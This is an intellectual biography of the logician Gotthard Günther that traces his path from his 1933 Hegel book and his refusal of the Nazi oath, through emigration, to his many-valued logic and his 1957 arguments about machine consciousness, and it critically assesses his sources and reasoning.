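# Gotthard Günther: from Hegel scholar to cybernetic philosopher at Illinois

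## Studies in Berlin and the 1933 doctorate on Hegel's logic

Gotthard Günther (1900–1984) was a German-born philosopher and logician who began as a Hegel scholar and ended his career as a professor in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. He held that the logic in use since Aristotle covers only part of exact reasoning, and that the German philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831) had worked with another part without being able to define it. Few philosophers took up his ideas, but engineers and biologists in cybernetics, the study of control, feedback and communication in machines and living things, had a practical reason to be interested because they wanted to describe systems that observe themselves. Günther had been looking for a logic of thought that reflects on itself since his Berlin years.

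Two-valued logic, also called classical or Aristotelian logic, treats every statement as either true or false. Denying the statement "The kettle is boiling" switches its value, and denying the denial restores the original value. Reflection is thinking about thinking itself, and not only about an object. A cook who sees the kettle and thinks that it is boiling is thinking about an object. If she then wonders what made her so sure, she is thinking about her own thought. Mediation is Hegel's term for how a further process of thought relates opposites such as subject and object. When a man remembers yesterday's anger, he is both the subject who remembers and the angry man he remembers, and the remembering connects the two.

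### Heim and Spengler

Günther grew up in a country parsonage in the Silesian mountains. The main source for his early reading is the autobiographical essay he wrote in his seventies, which opens *Philosophie in Selbstdarstellungen* (1975), a collection of such essays by eight philosophers. He saw his schooldays in the light of his later work, so the essay is better evidence for what he read than for what he concluded at the time.

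He also remembered asking a teacher what number he would get by adding a church, a crocodile, his mother and a toothache. The teacher answered that one can add such things only by treating each as a countable item and ignoring everything that makes it what it is. The boy thought there had to be a rational way to combine them that kept each recognisable. The teacher's procedure, which achieves generality by leaving things out, is very close to what Günther attacked in 1933 under the name "abstraction logic".

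In his father's library, Günther found *Das Weltbild der Zukunft* ("The World Picture of the Future", 1904) by the theologian Karl Heim. Heim claimed that the history of philosophy was over. He held that philosophy starts when a thinking subject steps back from the world, and that by 1900 thinkers had asked every question this position allows and given every possible answer. He reasoned that if all the answers to a question lead to equally hopeless difficulties, the question probably rests on a false assumption. He expected theology to replace philosophy. Günther agreed with him about the false questions but did not believe that philosophy could end. By 1975 he had turned this disagreement into a thesis about logic. He thought that the philosophy based on classical logic had used up its possibilities, and that Heim had mistaken the end of that period for the end of philosophy itself.

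Günther also took some vocabulary from Heim, who taught that concepts come in complementary pairs and describe relations, not self-contained things. Two of Heim's terms reappear in Günther's late writings. An exchange relation is one whose two members can swap places, as left and right do when one turns round, and an ordering relation is one whose members cannot.

Günther next read Oswald Spengler's *Der Untergang des Abendlandes* ("The Decline of the West"), in his last school years. Spengler denied that humanity has a single history. He held that each high culture rises and dies by itself, and that people then sink back to a primitive level. More than sixty years later Günther still called the denial of a single history the revolutionary part of Spengler's work, but he rejected the idea that people sink back. In the 1975 essay he suggested that the high cultures might be a passage to a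 further stage of history, though he added that he had not been thinking along these lines as a young man.

Günther's first book, *Grundzüge einer neuen Theorie des Denkens in Hegels Logik* (1933), or "Outlines of a New Theory of Thinking in Hegel's Logic", gives firmer evidence of what he took from Spengler early on. In it he borrowed Spengler's word "pseudomorphosis", a term from mineralogy for a mineral that has taken on the outer shape of a different crystal. Günther wrote that Hegel's logic was handed down in this condition, with new thoughts poured into old forms that could not hold them.

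### From Heidelberg to Berlin

The dates of Günther's studies come from two documents, the curriculum vitae in his Berlin doctoral file and an application for restitution that he filed in 1959. He enrolled at Heidelberg in 1920 but broke off his studies in 1921 for lack of money, when inflation had cut the paper mark to about a twenty-second of the gold mark. He then worked as a bank clerk. In 1925 he took the Prussian culture ministry's examination for gifted applicants, won a stipend and resumed his studies at the Friedrich-Wilhelms-Universität in Berlin.

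Short biographies wrongly present all this as one continuous course of study, and one of them also places the philosopher Eduard Spranger's lectures in Leipzig, where he had taught before he moved to Berlin. Günther is partly responsible for the first error, because his 1975 essay counts the semesters but omits the interruption and the bank.

Günther had wanted to study the history of philosophy in chronological order, and he dated Indian culture some 400 years before Greek. Heim had encouraged him in this too, with a passage that likens Western thinkers to a small quarrelsome family that has never seriously rebuilt its ancestral house. So Günther began with Sanskrit and a course in Pali, the language of the early Buddhist canon, added classical Chinese in the second semester and reached Western philosophy in the third. There he found the striving for exactness he had been missing. He gradually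 dropped Asian philosophy from his plans and turned to logic and the metaphysics tied to it. His first two publications, from 1926 and 1927, still belong to his earlier interest. The 1926 publication deals with structural differences between the "oriental" and the "occidental" psyche.

At this stage Günther's hero was Immanuel Kant, and he thought the *Critique of Pure Reason* was the highest achievement in all philosophy. He had read parts of Hegel's *Logic* but understood very little, and Hegel's attacks on formalism struck him as almost blasphemous.

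### Spranger's logic of the humanities

Günther went to Spranger's lectures because the lectures on logic bored him. Spranger's subject was the *Geisteswissenschaften*, roughly the humanities, including history, law, religion, and the study of language and art. Several German philosophers of the time were trying to develop a "logic of the humanities". Natural science already had a well-understood logic of concepts, laws and proofs. A historian who explains why a Roman law made sense to the Romans is also reasoning, well or badly, and these philosophers wanted to find the rules that govern that kind of reasoning.

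The humanities study the same material as Hegel's theory of "objective spirit", meaning thought that has taken lasting public shape in laws, customs and institutions. In a seminar on the theory, Spranger remarked that all future problems in philosophy would have to start from Hegel's *Logic*, and Günther remembered the sentence for the rest of his life. He read the *Phenomenology of Spirit* and then Hegel's several versions of the *Logic*, and after about a year he decided to switch from Kant to Hegel as his guide.

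Spranger had no interest in formal logic. Günther contributed that half of the programme, with some help from another Berlin teacher, Paul Hofmann, whom he thanked for making him feel how deep the crisis in the foundations of logic was at the time.

### The thesis and the book

Günther received his doctorate on 31 May 1933. His thesis, *Die logisch-methodischen Voraussetzungen von Hegels Theorie des Denkens* ("The Logical and Methodological Presuppositions of Hegel's Theory of Thinking"), is an extract from the *Grundzüge*, the larger work that Felix Meiner published in Leipzig the same year. Many accounts treat the two as one text. For example, the physicist Eberhard von Goldammer calls the book the dissertation in a set of notes named after it, *Gotthard Günther: Grundzüge einer neuen Theorie des Denkens in Hegels Logik* (2008).

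Günther opened the book by complaining that his colleagues were trying to build a logic of the humanities from the top, starting with the most developed and complicated products of the human mind. He proposed to start at the bottom by asking how much rationality the classical axioms can produce at all. These include identity (a thing is what it is), contradiction (a statement and its denial are not both true) and the excluded middle (one of the two is true). He concluded that they produce surprisingly little, and that if this were all the rationality there is, the humanities could not be sciences.

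Günther thought Hegel had seen this first, but Hegel's text is badly suited to proving it. Hegel presented his logic as the self-movement of the Absolute, in which the form of thinking cannot be separated from its content. A reader who accepts this has no independent standpoint from which to ask whether the method is valid. If a reader rejects it, Hegel replies that a method considered apart from its content is not worth asking about. Günther therefore read Hegel partly "in conscious opposition to his statements about himself", and looked for the form of reasoning that Hegel practised, whatever Hegel believed he was doing.

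### Hegel against formalism

The most obvious obstacle to this argument is that Hegel despised the kind of formal scheme Günther hoped to extract from his work. The passage on mediation near the end of the *Science of Logic*, which von Goldammer reprints, shows both the appeal and the difficulty of formalizing Hegel. Hegel describes how a first, immediate thought passes over into its opposite. The opposite keeps the thought within itself, because it is the negative of that particular thought and not an empty nothing. Negating this negative then leads back to something positive, which now includes the path that led to it. The movement has ordered steps, and one can see why a logician would want to write it down. Yet in the same pages Hegel mocks contemporaries who applied the bare three-step scheme to everything. He adds that a sentence like "the finite is infinite" cannot express the thought,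 because the result of the movement is itself an activity rather than something fixed.

Günther replied that Hegel had conflated "formal" and "abstract". Traditional logic is both, because it deals with contents that are accidental and foreign to thought, such as kettles or Romans, and must disregard them to reach general conclusions. When thinking takes itself as its theme, its content is thought's own generality, so there is nothing foreign to leave out. A logic of reflection could therefore be strictly formal without being abstract, and Hegel's polemics would not apply to it. Günther noted that Hegel himself distinguished abstract from non-abstract form in Aristotle. He also saw an example of non-abstract form in Spranger's "forms of life", types of human character that did not seem to him to be products of abstraction.

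This is a plausible reading of Hegel's polemics but a much weaker argument that the new logic exists, as Günther knew. He wrote that one was entitled to look for such a logic because nobody had proved it impossible, but that for the moment it was all conjecture. He conceded that Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Hegel's predecessor, had thought it impossible in principle, and that Hegel had not entirely refuted Fichte's reasons. The distinction between formal and abstract also does little to answer Hegel's other complaint, that fixed expressions cannot express a movement, since a calculus also consists of fixed signs. Günther explicitly accepted that if no general form of thinking could be found in the idealist systems, they were imaginative poems made of concepts, and serious people should turn away from them as soon as possible.

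The logical empiricists, who wanted philosophy to use the methods of science and modern logic, took roughly that view. In a 1951 book that von Goldammer quotes, Hans Reichenbach granted that Hegel had noticed a real pattern in history, a swing from one extreme to the other and then a union of both. He objected that Hegel had exaggerated this pattern into a law of logic. Günther agreed with Reichenbach that Hegel does not fit into classical logic, but he thought the fault lay with the logic rather than with Hegel.

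### Two themes and a missing chapter

Günther concluded at the end of the second chapter that traditional logic is a logic of pure being. It treats whatever one thinks of, even nothing, as something that is. This makes it incomplete but not false, and Günther insisted that Hegel's dialectic depends on the classical axioms being valid, since its difficulties arise only because they hold.

Günther argued that we can think about any content in two ways. The word "being," for example, can refer to the things that exist outside the mind or to the sense of the word, which is what we mean when we say that something is. Classical logic, he argued, includes the first theme, being, but lacks the second, meaning, which Hegel usually calls reflection. Mediation takes place between the two themes.

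The book's last chapter presents mediation as an unsolved problem. In the preface to the second edition, dated December 1977, Günther revealed that the manuscript had contained a sixth chapter attempting a solution. He withdrew it before offering the book to Meiner because the technique seemed amateurish to him. He had treated the two themes as mirror images that can change places, like true and false, but a simple swap cannot express the asymmetry of reflection. The cook's thought about her own certainty includes both the kettle and her first thought of it, while the first thought includes only the kettle.

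He still expected to turn all of this into a calculus, a system of symbols with rules for operating on them. In a footnote to the introduction, he argued that the rationality of thinking about thinking is as impossible to picture as higher mathematics, so in many cases only symbolic logic can supply compelling proofs. He hoped to present the logical skeleton of Hegel's *Logic* in symbols "in a few years", but admitted that existing symbolic logic, built with natural science in view, lacked many of the tools. In another footnote, he promised that a later work would give an exact solution to Bertrand Russell's paradoxes, such as that of the class of all classes that do not contain themselves, which contains itself exactly if it does not. He was still working on the formal calculus decades later, at Illinois.

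### Hartmann's question and the reception

Günther's book opens with a remark by Nicolai Hartmann, a leading Hegel interpreter, that no one had yet learned to "read" Hegel. Hartmann asked the doctoral candidate whether the ambiguity of his title was deliberate. The "new theory of thinking in Hegel's logic" could be Hegel's theory, new compared with the earlier tradition, or Günther's own. Günther was delighted and said that he had intended the ambiguity. More than forty years later, he still could not separate Hegel's share from his own. By 1977 he called Hegel merely the occasion for the book and said he could have started from Fichte or Friedrich Schelling, though it would have been harder.

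This admission is awkward for a work of Hegel scholarship, because readers cannot tell which parts of the theory are supposed to match Hegel. It may help explain the book's reception. Günther recalled a few lukewarm words of approval and complained that the book had not led any well-known Hegel interpreter to seriously question their own picture of Hegel. *Theologische Revue* gave it a review of up to three pages in 1934, and von Goldammer lists two further reviewers, Herbert Marcuse in 1937 and Karl Korsch, both Marxists with their own stake in Hegel. The book is also very hard to read. Günther warned in the introduction that only people who already knew Hegel's terminology could read the second chapter, and advised everyone else to skip to its last five pages.

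The lack of response to his book did not worry Günther at first. Many others were working on the logic of the humanities, and he thought the book contributed to that work. He understood only years later how far its claim of an undiscovered rationality had put him outside the philosophy of his day.

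## Leipzig, the refused oath and emigration, 1933–1940

After his doctorate Günther lived for a time on his stipend and earned a gliding licence. He later said that skiing and flying had given him a sense for mechanical things, and that without it he could not have written the papers that took him to Illinois. From 1934 he often went to Jena, where the Rudolf Eucken House held working meetings of philosophers and natural scientists. According to Kai Lorenz's *Tertium Datur*, the fullest study of Günther's life and thought, the people he met there included the philosophers Arnold Gehlen and Helmut Schelsky and the physicists Pascual Jordan and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Schelsky, the younger of the two philosophers, later became a well-known sociologist.

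Günther was especially interested in the physicists. Quantum mechanics was about to bring physics and chemistry under one set of principles, and he saw this as the beginning of a logic that might one day cover every field of knowledge. He discussed with Weizsäcker what the new theory meant for the logic of the natural sciences.

### Gehlen's assistant

On 1 May 1935 Günther became assistant to Gehlen, who was four years younger and directed the philosophical institute at the University of Leipzig. He held the post for exactly two years. Lorenz gives 1934–1936 in a footnote elsewhere in his book, but the exact dates are better evidence. Schelsky had a supplementary assistantship at the institute and later took over Günther's post. Gehlen joined the Nazi party in 1933 and Schelsky in 1937. Günther's wife, the psychologist Marie Hendel, was Jewish.

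The three men shared an interest in German idealism, the philosophy of Kant, Fichte, Schelling and Hegel, which they treated as work to be continued rather than as history. The collection *Theorie der Willensfreiheit und frühe philosophische Schriften*, which reprints Gehlen's early work, includes pieces on the idealists' concept of reality and on idealism and human action. Unlike the other two, Günther was still looking to the idealists for the formal logic he had announced in 1933, which he expected to write in symbols.

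In 1937 he and Schelsky published a joint volume of essays, *Christliche Metaphysik und das Schicksal des modernen Bewusstseins* ("Christian Metaphysics and the Destiny of the Modern Mind"). Lorenz notes that Günther soon returned to the central ideas of his contribution in other work. Günther also connected Christian metaphysics with the destiny of the modern mind in *Die philosophische Einheit der Wissenschaften* ("The Philosophical Unity of the Sciences", 1937), a long essay for Eucken's journal *Die Tatwelt*. He began with the breakup of the medieval Christian system of knowledge and asked why nobody since Descartes had managed to build another.

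### Why thought does not fit into being

Günther found the failure surprising because he thought a unified system of the sciences ought to be possible. Any piece of knowledge must be something a conscious person could know, and a person's consciousness is a unity, so all the sciences should somehow fit together within it.

He blamed the failure on an old assumption, that thinking and being match each other completely. To test it he borrowed a term from set theory. Two collections have the same power if one can pair off their members with none left over. Günther wrote S for being, D⁰ for everything that is thought, taken as content, and D¹ for thinking as an activity that reflects on itself. He then set out the traditional view as an inference:

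- S ≡ D⁰ (being matches the contents of thought)
- D⁰ ≡ D¹ (the contents of thought match the activity of thinking)
- therefore S ≡ D¹ (being matches the activity of thinking)

If this were right, one could translate everything about the thinking subject into statements about things. Günther denied that the contents of thought match the activity of thinking. If every statement about thinking belonged to the class D⁰, he argued, then that claim would have to belong to D⁰ too, since it is itself a statement about thinking. But the claim is about D⁰ as a whole, and in his view a statement about a whole class cannot be a member of it. So at least one statement about thinking falls outside D⁰. He concluded that thought has an infinitely higher power than being.

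Günther's argument is weaker than he believed. A statement about a whole class can also belong to that class, as "Every sentence in this book is in English" does if it is printed in an English book. Bertrand Russell had banned such statements from his logic to avoid paradoxes, but Günther needed to justify the ban and did not. His conclusion goes too far even if one accepts the ban. In set theory, adding one member, or even an endless list of members, to an infinite collection leaves its power unchanged. Günther had at most shown that something is always left over when thought describes itself.

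That more modest result was enough to support most of his later argument. A self-conscious person can always reflect on whatever she has just thought, so classical logic is too narrow to describe self-consciousness, as he had argued in 1933. He now proposed that every concept contains both of his earlier themes, being and reflection, and that as the share of one rises, the share of the other falls. At one extreme a person is so absorbed in a thing that she forgets herself, and at the other she is aware only of her own thinking.

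This let him order the theoretical sciences by how fully they are absorbed in their object, with physics the most absorbed, then biology, and formal logic the least. Even physics retains some reflection, he argued, citing Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty relation. Heisenberg had written that the world could no longer be divided quite sharply into subject and object. The relation limits how precisely certain pairs of quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, can be fixed together. It contains no term for consciousness, so Günther's argument also depended on a philosophical reading of the physics.

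### Will and time

The most original part of the essay concerns the will. Günther imagined thought turning to examine the formal logic of self-consciousness. Its object would then be something subjective, which by his own argument it could not treat as a thing. He proposed that one can instead think of a subject as a will, as something that decides. For example, a cook who sees her colleague hesitate over the kettle takes him to be making up his mind. He is the object of her thought but remains a subject. Günther added in a footnote that one's own thinking is also real only because one wants to think.

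He therefore added a second group of sciences, ranging from history and sociology to law and ethics, which deal with people as agents. To connect the two groups, he returned to a problem he had failed to solve in the withdrawn chapter of his first book, where he had treated thinking and willing as mirror images. He now argued that they are not, because time comes between them. If I decide to think, the thinking comes after the decision, and if I think about decisions that people have already made, I am thinking about history. The past is settled and open to knowledge, while the future is open to the will, and the two meet only in the present. This made Hegel's mediation something that happens in time.

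This was an advance on the swap, since time has a direction. But Günther still had no formula for how will and thought pass into one another in each present moment, and he ended by calling the search for one the highest task of his theory. In a paper for the International Congress of Philosophy in Paris, also from 1937, he looked for the logical foundations of a philosophy of history and already spoke of a "structural theory of history".

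Gehlen probably had some influence on Günther's emphasis on the will. In his 1975 essay, Günther called Gehlen's *Theorie der Willensfreiheit* ("Theory of the Freedom of the Will") profound and said that it had impressed him intensely, though he did not say what he took from it. Gehlen's book has a chapter on the problem of freedom in "reflection on reflection", and Günther brought in the will at exactly the point where thought reflects on its own reflection. However, he did not mention Gehlen in the *Tatwelt* essay, and he could have found the priority of the will in Kant, whose phrase "primacy of practical reason" he used. He was still engaging with his Leipzig colleagues' ideas after 1952, when he wrote the unpublished manuscript *Metaphysik der Institution*, which has a chapter on Gehlen's and Schelsky's theses about "permanent reflection".

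### The Jena lectureship and the oath

When the assistantship ended on 1 May 1937, Günther was negotiating with the University of Jena for a lectureship. Jena accepted his 1933 book as his Habilitation thesis, the second major work a German scholar needs to qualify as a university teacher. Bruno Bauch, who had held a chair at Jena, lived until 1942, so Lorenz cannot be right that the university was creating the post to replace him after his death. The *Zeitschrift für Deutsche Kulturphilosophie* (1937) still listed Bauch among its contributors and marked only Heinrich Rickert with the cross for the dead.

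According to Lorenz, nothing seemed to block the appointment until Günther refused to sign the part of the civil servant's oath that bound him to Hitler. Gehlen and Schelsky, probably mainly Schelsky, urged him to treat it as meaningless bureaucracy so that he could go on working, but he still refused.

Günther's marriage gave him a strong reason to refuse. His wife, Marie Hendel, whom he had married in 1929, was Jewish. From early 1933 the regime pushed her out of academic work, and she eventually went into exile in Italy. The marriage also means that the oath may not have been the only obstacle to the post. The German civil service law of January 1937 barred people with Jewish spouses from becoming officials. If the Jena post required a civil servant's oath, this rule presumably applied to it, and signing the oath would not have been enough to secure his career.

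The written evidence that Lorenz cites for the refusal dates from more than twenty years after the event. Günther described it in a petition to the German consulate general in Atlanta in March 1959, when he was seeking compensation as a victim of Nazi persecution. Schelsky supported him in two letters to a Hamburg lawyer that year. According to Schelsky, Günther had said he would never declare allegiance to National Socialism or Hitler, had refused to sign, and had kept up relations with his wife "almost demonstratively". In January 1960 Gehlen told the federal interior ministry that everyone who knew Günther, including students, had known of his opposition to the regime.

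Both men were trying to help a former colleague, and Schelsky was also among those who helped him look for a German chair. As former party members, they may have liked to be remembered for keeping an open opponent of the regime on their staff. Still, they had been there, and they agreed about his politics. The story that they advised him to sign does them little credit, so it is hard to see why anyone would have invented it for their benefit. On balance the refusal is credible, but a document from Jena would be much stronger evidence than another recollection.

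Heinz von Foerster, who later employed Günther at Illinois, told a livelier version in a 1997 interview with Lorenz and Gernot Grube. According to him, Günther said he would sign with the greatest pleasure but could not because the German was so bad. Günther then went to Milan on a university invitation, and friends telephoned to warn him that nobody believed his excuse and that he had better not come back. Von Foerster placed all this in Halle, where Günther had no post, and Lorenz corrected it to Leipzig. The anecdote is good evidence that Günther enjoyed telling the story, but it cannot confirm the story because von Foerster heard it from him. In the account of these years in his 1975 essay, Günther mentioned neither the oath nor Jena. He went straight from the assistantship to South Africa, noting only that his wife was Jewish.

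### Italy, Stellenbosch and the United States

Günther joined his wife in Italy. The *Tatwelt* essay gives his address as "Leipzig, at present Monte San Vigilio", so he was spending time there in 1937 while still naming Leipzig as his home. The couple then went to South Africa, where she had relatives and he had been offered a Carnegie lectureship at the University of Stellenbosch, near Cape Town.

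The sources disagree about when Günther arrived in South Africa. He wrote in 1975 that he had gone there "already in 1937". Lorenz dates the offer from Stellenbosch to 1938. Eberhard von Goldammer's short biography, *About Gotthard Günther*, also gives 1938 as the year Günther followed his wife, who had emigrated in 1933. The later date fits better because Günther taught at Stellenbosch for two years and entered the United States in 1940, so an arrival in 1937 would leave a year unaccounted for. He may have confused the year he left Germany with the year he reached Africa.

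After the two years, Stellenbosch offered him a vacant professorship, but he turned it down. In his 1959 compensation application he explained that he had by then worked out the basic outlines of his new logic, and knew that he belonged where the most advanced research in mathematical logic was being done. He gave much the same reason in 1975. It is believable partly because a man seeking compensation for a lost career had little to gain by reporting that he had refused a chair. But it may not have been his only reason. Stellenbosch was a centre of Afrikaner nationalism, and von Foerster remembered Günther joking that he had gone from one "paradise" to another.

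His writings from these years show why he wanted to be near the logicians. In "Metaphysik, Logik und Theorie der Reflexion", he tried to draw up a scheme for the circular structure of reflection and decided that the foundations of symbolic logic would have to be widened to hold it. The editors of his collected essays date the piece to 1935, but Lorenz dates it to 1937 or 1938 because it cites books from 1937 and takes an important term from one of them. Lorenz finds that around this time Günther first considered that a calculus for Hegel's dialectic would need more than two-valued logic.

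He took up the question again in 1940 in "Logistik und Transzendentallogik", where he discussed the logicians Alfred Tarski, Kurt Gödel and Rudolf Carnap. He argued that a logic cannot study the principle on which it works, so one cannot use the methods of exact science to examine those same methods. Tarski had already proved a related result, that one can define truth for a sufficiently rich formal language only in a richer one. But Tarski's richer languages still use only two values, true and false. Günther had an argument for more than one level of logic but still needed one for more than two values.

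He and his wife left for the United States that year. He had no job waiting there and no wealthy relatives or friends to support him.

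## Many-valued logic, science fiction and machine consciousness, 1940–1961

Günther's first American job was teaching philosophy at Colby College in Maine. Accounts differ on the dates, and his own gives none. He remembered that the college expected twelve hours of lectures and seminars a week, and that he soon detested it. When he saw a slim chance of living some other way, he moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he taught a few adult education classes and spent most of his time in Harvard's Widener Library. Engelbert Kronthaler (2014), in *anmerkungen zu »Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen« und zu seinem Autor*, dates a research grant there to 1944.

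In Cambridge he made friends with the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose *Geist der Utopie* he had admired since his student days. Exact logic meant nothing to Bloch, so they discussed everything except what Günther saw as the task of philosophy. Günther remained very short of money until 1952, when the Bollingen Foundation began to support him for about nine years. According to Kronthaler, he owed his new research grant that year to a suggestion by the logician Kurt Gödel, with whom he corresponded at length.

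### Trillions of operations

Around 1945 Günther took up many-valued logic, which has three or more truth values instead of just true and false. Emil Post and Jan Łukasiewicz had been building such systems since about 1920. Their mathematics was sound, but it was unclear what most of it meant.

A logical operation such as "and" takes the values of some statements and returns one value. Two statements with two possible values each can combine in four ways, and an operation can return either value in each case. This makes 2^(2^2) = 16 possible operations. The number grows very quickly with more values or more statements:

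| Values | Statements | Combinations | Possible operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 19,683 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |

Günther compared the 16 operations of two-valued logic with two variables to the 7.6 trillion of three-valued logic with three, because he thought that a logic with three values needed three variables. It is fairer to compare logics with the same number of variables, which gives 16 against 19,683 for two variables and 256 against 7.6 trillion for three. Łukasiewicz had read his third value as "possible", which suits statements about the future, and others read the extra values as probabilities. Günther objected that such readings could not cover so many operations, and that nobody had even looked for a principle that would identify individual ones. He could cite the logician J. M. Bocheński, who wrote in 1956 that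 some of the operations seemed to have no logical interpretation and that most specialists had become sceptical.

The numbers are less damaging than they look, because logicians do not give a separate meaning to each of the 256 two-valued operations on three statements either. They build them from "and" and "not", and Post had shown that a few basic operations are enough in his systems too. But logicians still have to explain what the basic operations and the third value stand for, and Günther had found a real weakness there.

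### A value for the other person

Günther proposed that the extra values mark levels of reflection, and with them the difference between one thinking subject and another, rather than degrees of truth. *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (1957), "The Consciousness of Machines", gives an accessible account with three values: being, simple reflection and double reflection. When the cook looks at the kettle, the kettle is being and her thought of it is simple reflection. Her awareness of the difference between the two is double reflection. The third value includes the other two, which gave Günther the asymmetry that his withdrawn chapter of 1933 had lacked.

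He then paired the values. Each pair forms an ordinary two-valued logic, and he assigned each a place in experience:

| Pair | Place in experience | Value preferred in his main example |
|---|---|---|
| being and simple reflection | "it" | simple reflection |
| simple and double reflection | "I" | double reflection |
| being and double reflection | "you" | being |

A cook knows her own thinking as something she does. She believes her colleague has the same inner life, but she encounters him as part of the world and never experiences his thinking herself. For him the roles are reversed. Günther thought two-valued logic could not express this difference between one's own subjectivity and another person's, because it has one place for objects and only one for subjects.

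The last column shows how the pairs work together. When two different values are combined, "and" gives false and "or" gives true. Choosing "and" or "or" separately for each of the three pairs produces eight three-valued operations. Six of them rank the values in order, while the other two form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. Günther valued these two most. He thought that classical logic always places being above thought, whereas in these operations no value is on top, and he saw this as the formal core of what Hegel called absolute mediation.

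This gives a clear meaning to eight operations but leaves 19,675 others unexplained, even counting only operations on two statements. It is also doubtful that "I" and "you" require a third value. "I am hungry" can be true when the cook says it and false when her colleague does, but a logician can handle this with two values by recording who is speaking. Günther would have replied that this treats the speaker as just another object. Yet he conceded that any actual person's thinking always remains two-valued. His third value therefore describes how several standpoints are related, which may be a new logic or may be a theory about people who all use two-valued logic.

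Günther first publicly connected the difference between "I" and "you" with many-valued logic in 1953, at the Eleventh International Congress of Philosophy in Brussels. Some accounts wrongly place the congress in Amsterdam.

### Campbell, Asimov and the robots

Günther became an American citizen in April 1948, about two and a half years after he first could have. He had waited because he did not want to belong to a country whose rhythm of life he could not understand. An anthology of science fiction that he came across by chance helped change his mind. It struck him as quite unlike Jules Verne or the German novels of the future, and he set out to meet the people who wrote it. In New York he joined regular gatherings of writers, engineers and scientists, where he got to know Isaac Asimov, a biochemist as well as a novelist. He also began a friendship of more than twenty years with John W. Campbell,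 the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*.

The philosophy journals had unanimously rejected a stricter version of Günther's paper on many-valued logic, so he published "The Logical Parallax" in Campbell's magazine. He dated it to November 1953 in his autobiography but to October 1952 in a note to his book on machines. The later date fits better with his statement that three articles on interstellar travel, which used many-valued logic to analyse space and time, followed in 1954. Campbell's interest does not show that the journals were wrong, because he liked bold ideas of very uneven quality. In 1950, for example, he had introduced his readers to L. Ron Hubbard's Dianetics.

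In 1952 Günther tried to bring science fiction to Germany with a series for the publisher Karl Rauch in Düsseldorf, which included Asimov's *I, Robot*. The series failed commercially and ended after four volumes. Günther wrote an afterword for it on Asimov's robots, *Die zweite Maschine* ("The Second Machine", 1952), in which he first worked out his view of technology.

### Two kinds of machine

The afterword begins with a history of tools. An ape that grabs a stick only lengthens its arm. A person who puts a pole under a boulder has placed some intelligence outside the body, in the ratio between the lever's long and short ends. A tool is half nature and half mind, and Günther thought that tools gradually become independent of both. Steel and plastics replace wood and bone, and the water mill no longer needs an arm to drive it. People handle a tool and operate a machine, but a thermostat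 needs only occasional maintenance.

Günther called all machines that work through moving parts "Archimedean", after the lever. They include both a Rolls-Royce and a log used as a roller. A second kind of machine has no moving parts, and his book on machines quotes Campbell's examples, the electric transformer and the transistor. The purpose of this second kind is to produce and communicate information, whereas Archimedean machines move things.

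A machine can meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other. A transformer has no moving parts but does not process information, while the computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century was to consist largely of gear wheels. In an article for the magazine *Startling Stories*, Günther told readers that ENIAC, UNIVAC and the other electronic computers of the day could not think, and that even their most advanced successors never would.

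### Why information is neither matter nor mind

*Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* grew out of a lecture that Günther gave in Hamburg in the winter of 1955–56, at the invitation of Schelsky and Weizsäcker. He wrote the more technical second part in Chicago the following spring. The publisher printed 3,000 copies in 1957 and brought out an edition twice as long in 1963.

Günther started from a remark by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name: "Information is information, not matter or energy." The same message can travel as ink, sound or electric current. Günther added that information is not mind either, since engineers can measure it and build devices that process it but have no inner life. He concluded that reality has three components (object, subject and a process between them) and that two-valued logic has no place for the third.

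One can accept Wiener's remark without going this far. A tune is not identical with any violin, but it doesn't need a separate region of reality, because it is a pattern in physical things. Information may be a pattern of the same sort. A third category doesn't require a third logical value either. Chemists recognise gases as well as solids and liquids, and "this is a gas" is still either true or false. Günther answered that the classical tradition defines mind as whatever is not an object, so a third category would contradict it. But one could resolve that contradiction by giving up the definition and keeping the logic.

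### Teaching matter to think

Günther next set out to show that matter can do some of the work of thought. He agreed with critics that it was mad to expect reasoning from a cigarette lighter or a coffee mill. Causes fully determine what such things do, he argued, which leaves no room for reasons. Subatomic laws, by contrast, are only statistical, and he thought engineers could use the gaps in causation to make an object behave according to meaningful motives.

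This is the weakest part of the book. Chance in quantum mechanics follows exact statistical laws, and if motives regularly filled the gaps, the statistics would presumably change. The gaps are also unnecessary, because a chess program makes moves for which one can give good reasons while running on circuits that engineers have made as predictable as they can.

Günther also argued formally that some reflection exists neither in me nor in you but only in things. The table for his circular operation has nine lines, and the pairs for "I" and "you" cover seven of them. He based his conclusion on the other two, which combine being with simple reflection. However, two lines would be missing whatever the values stood for, just as they would be in a table of red, yellow and green if the pair of red and yellow were left out. His conclusion therefore depends entirely on how he had interpreted the pairs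 beforehand.

### Consciousness without a self

In 1957 Günther thought machines could take over unusually many functions for the time, including memory, forgetting, spontaneity, decision, the pursuit of goals, learning and intelligence. He also included a part of freedom, because information theory measures a message by how many other messages the sender could have chosen. A machine could take over only the part of each function that mathematics can handle. He argued that any function engineers can build was never part of the inner self, although people had mistaken it for that.

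That inference is hasty, because building a machine that stores data does not show that the cook's kind of memory is an illusion. When she remembers her first kitchen, she also knows that she was the one who stood in it. Günther partly admitted this when he wrote that nothing of the inward depth of such functions passes into the machine.

Günther thought that machines could become more and more like minds, with no fixed limit, and that people could turn more and more of their own thinking into mechanism, without machine and mind ever meeting. He borrowed the theological idea that the human mind is an analogy of God's, and said that a machine would likewise have an analogy of human consciousness. It would respond to the meaning of a command, and people would feel compelled to call its behaviour conscious. But it would have only being and simple reflection, and because it lacked double reflection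 it would have no self.

Günther's main reason for keeping the self out of reach came from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby argued that someone may convince me that what I saw was an illusion or a dream, but nobody can convince me that there was no one there to have the experience. This is a good point about what I can know about myself, but it does not settle what produces a self or whether a machine could have one, since a conscious machine would be just as certain of its own experience. Günther's own analysis of "you" also makes it harder to deny that a machine could have a self. The cook has no direct access to her colleague's inner life, but she still assumes he has one. Günther could refuse to assume the same of a machine only because he had decided that nothing people can build counts as a self.

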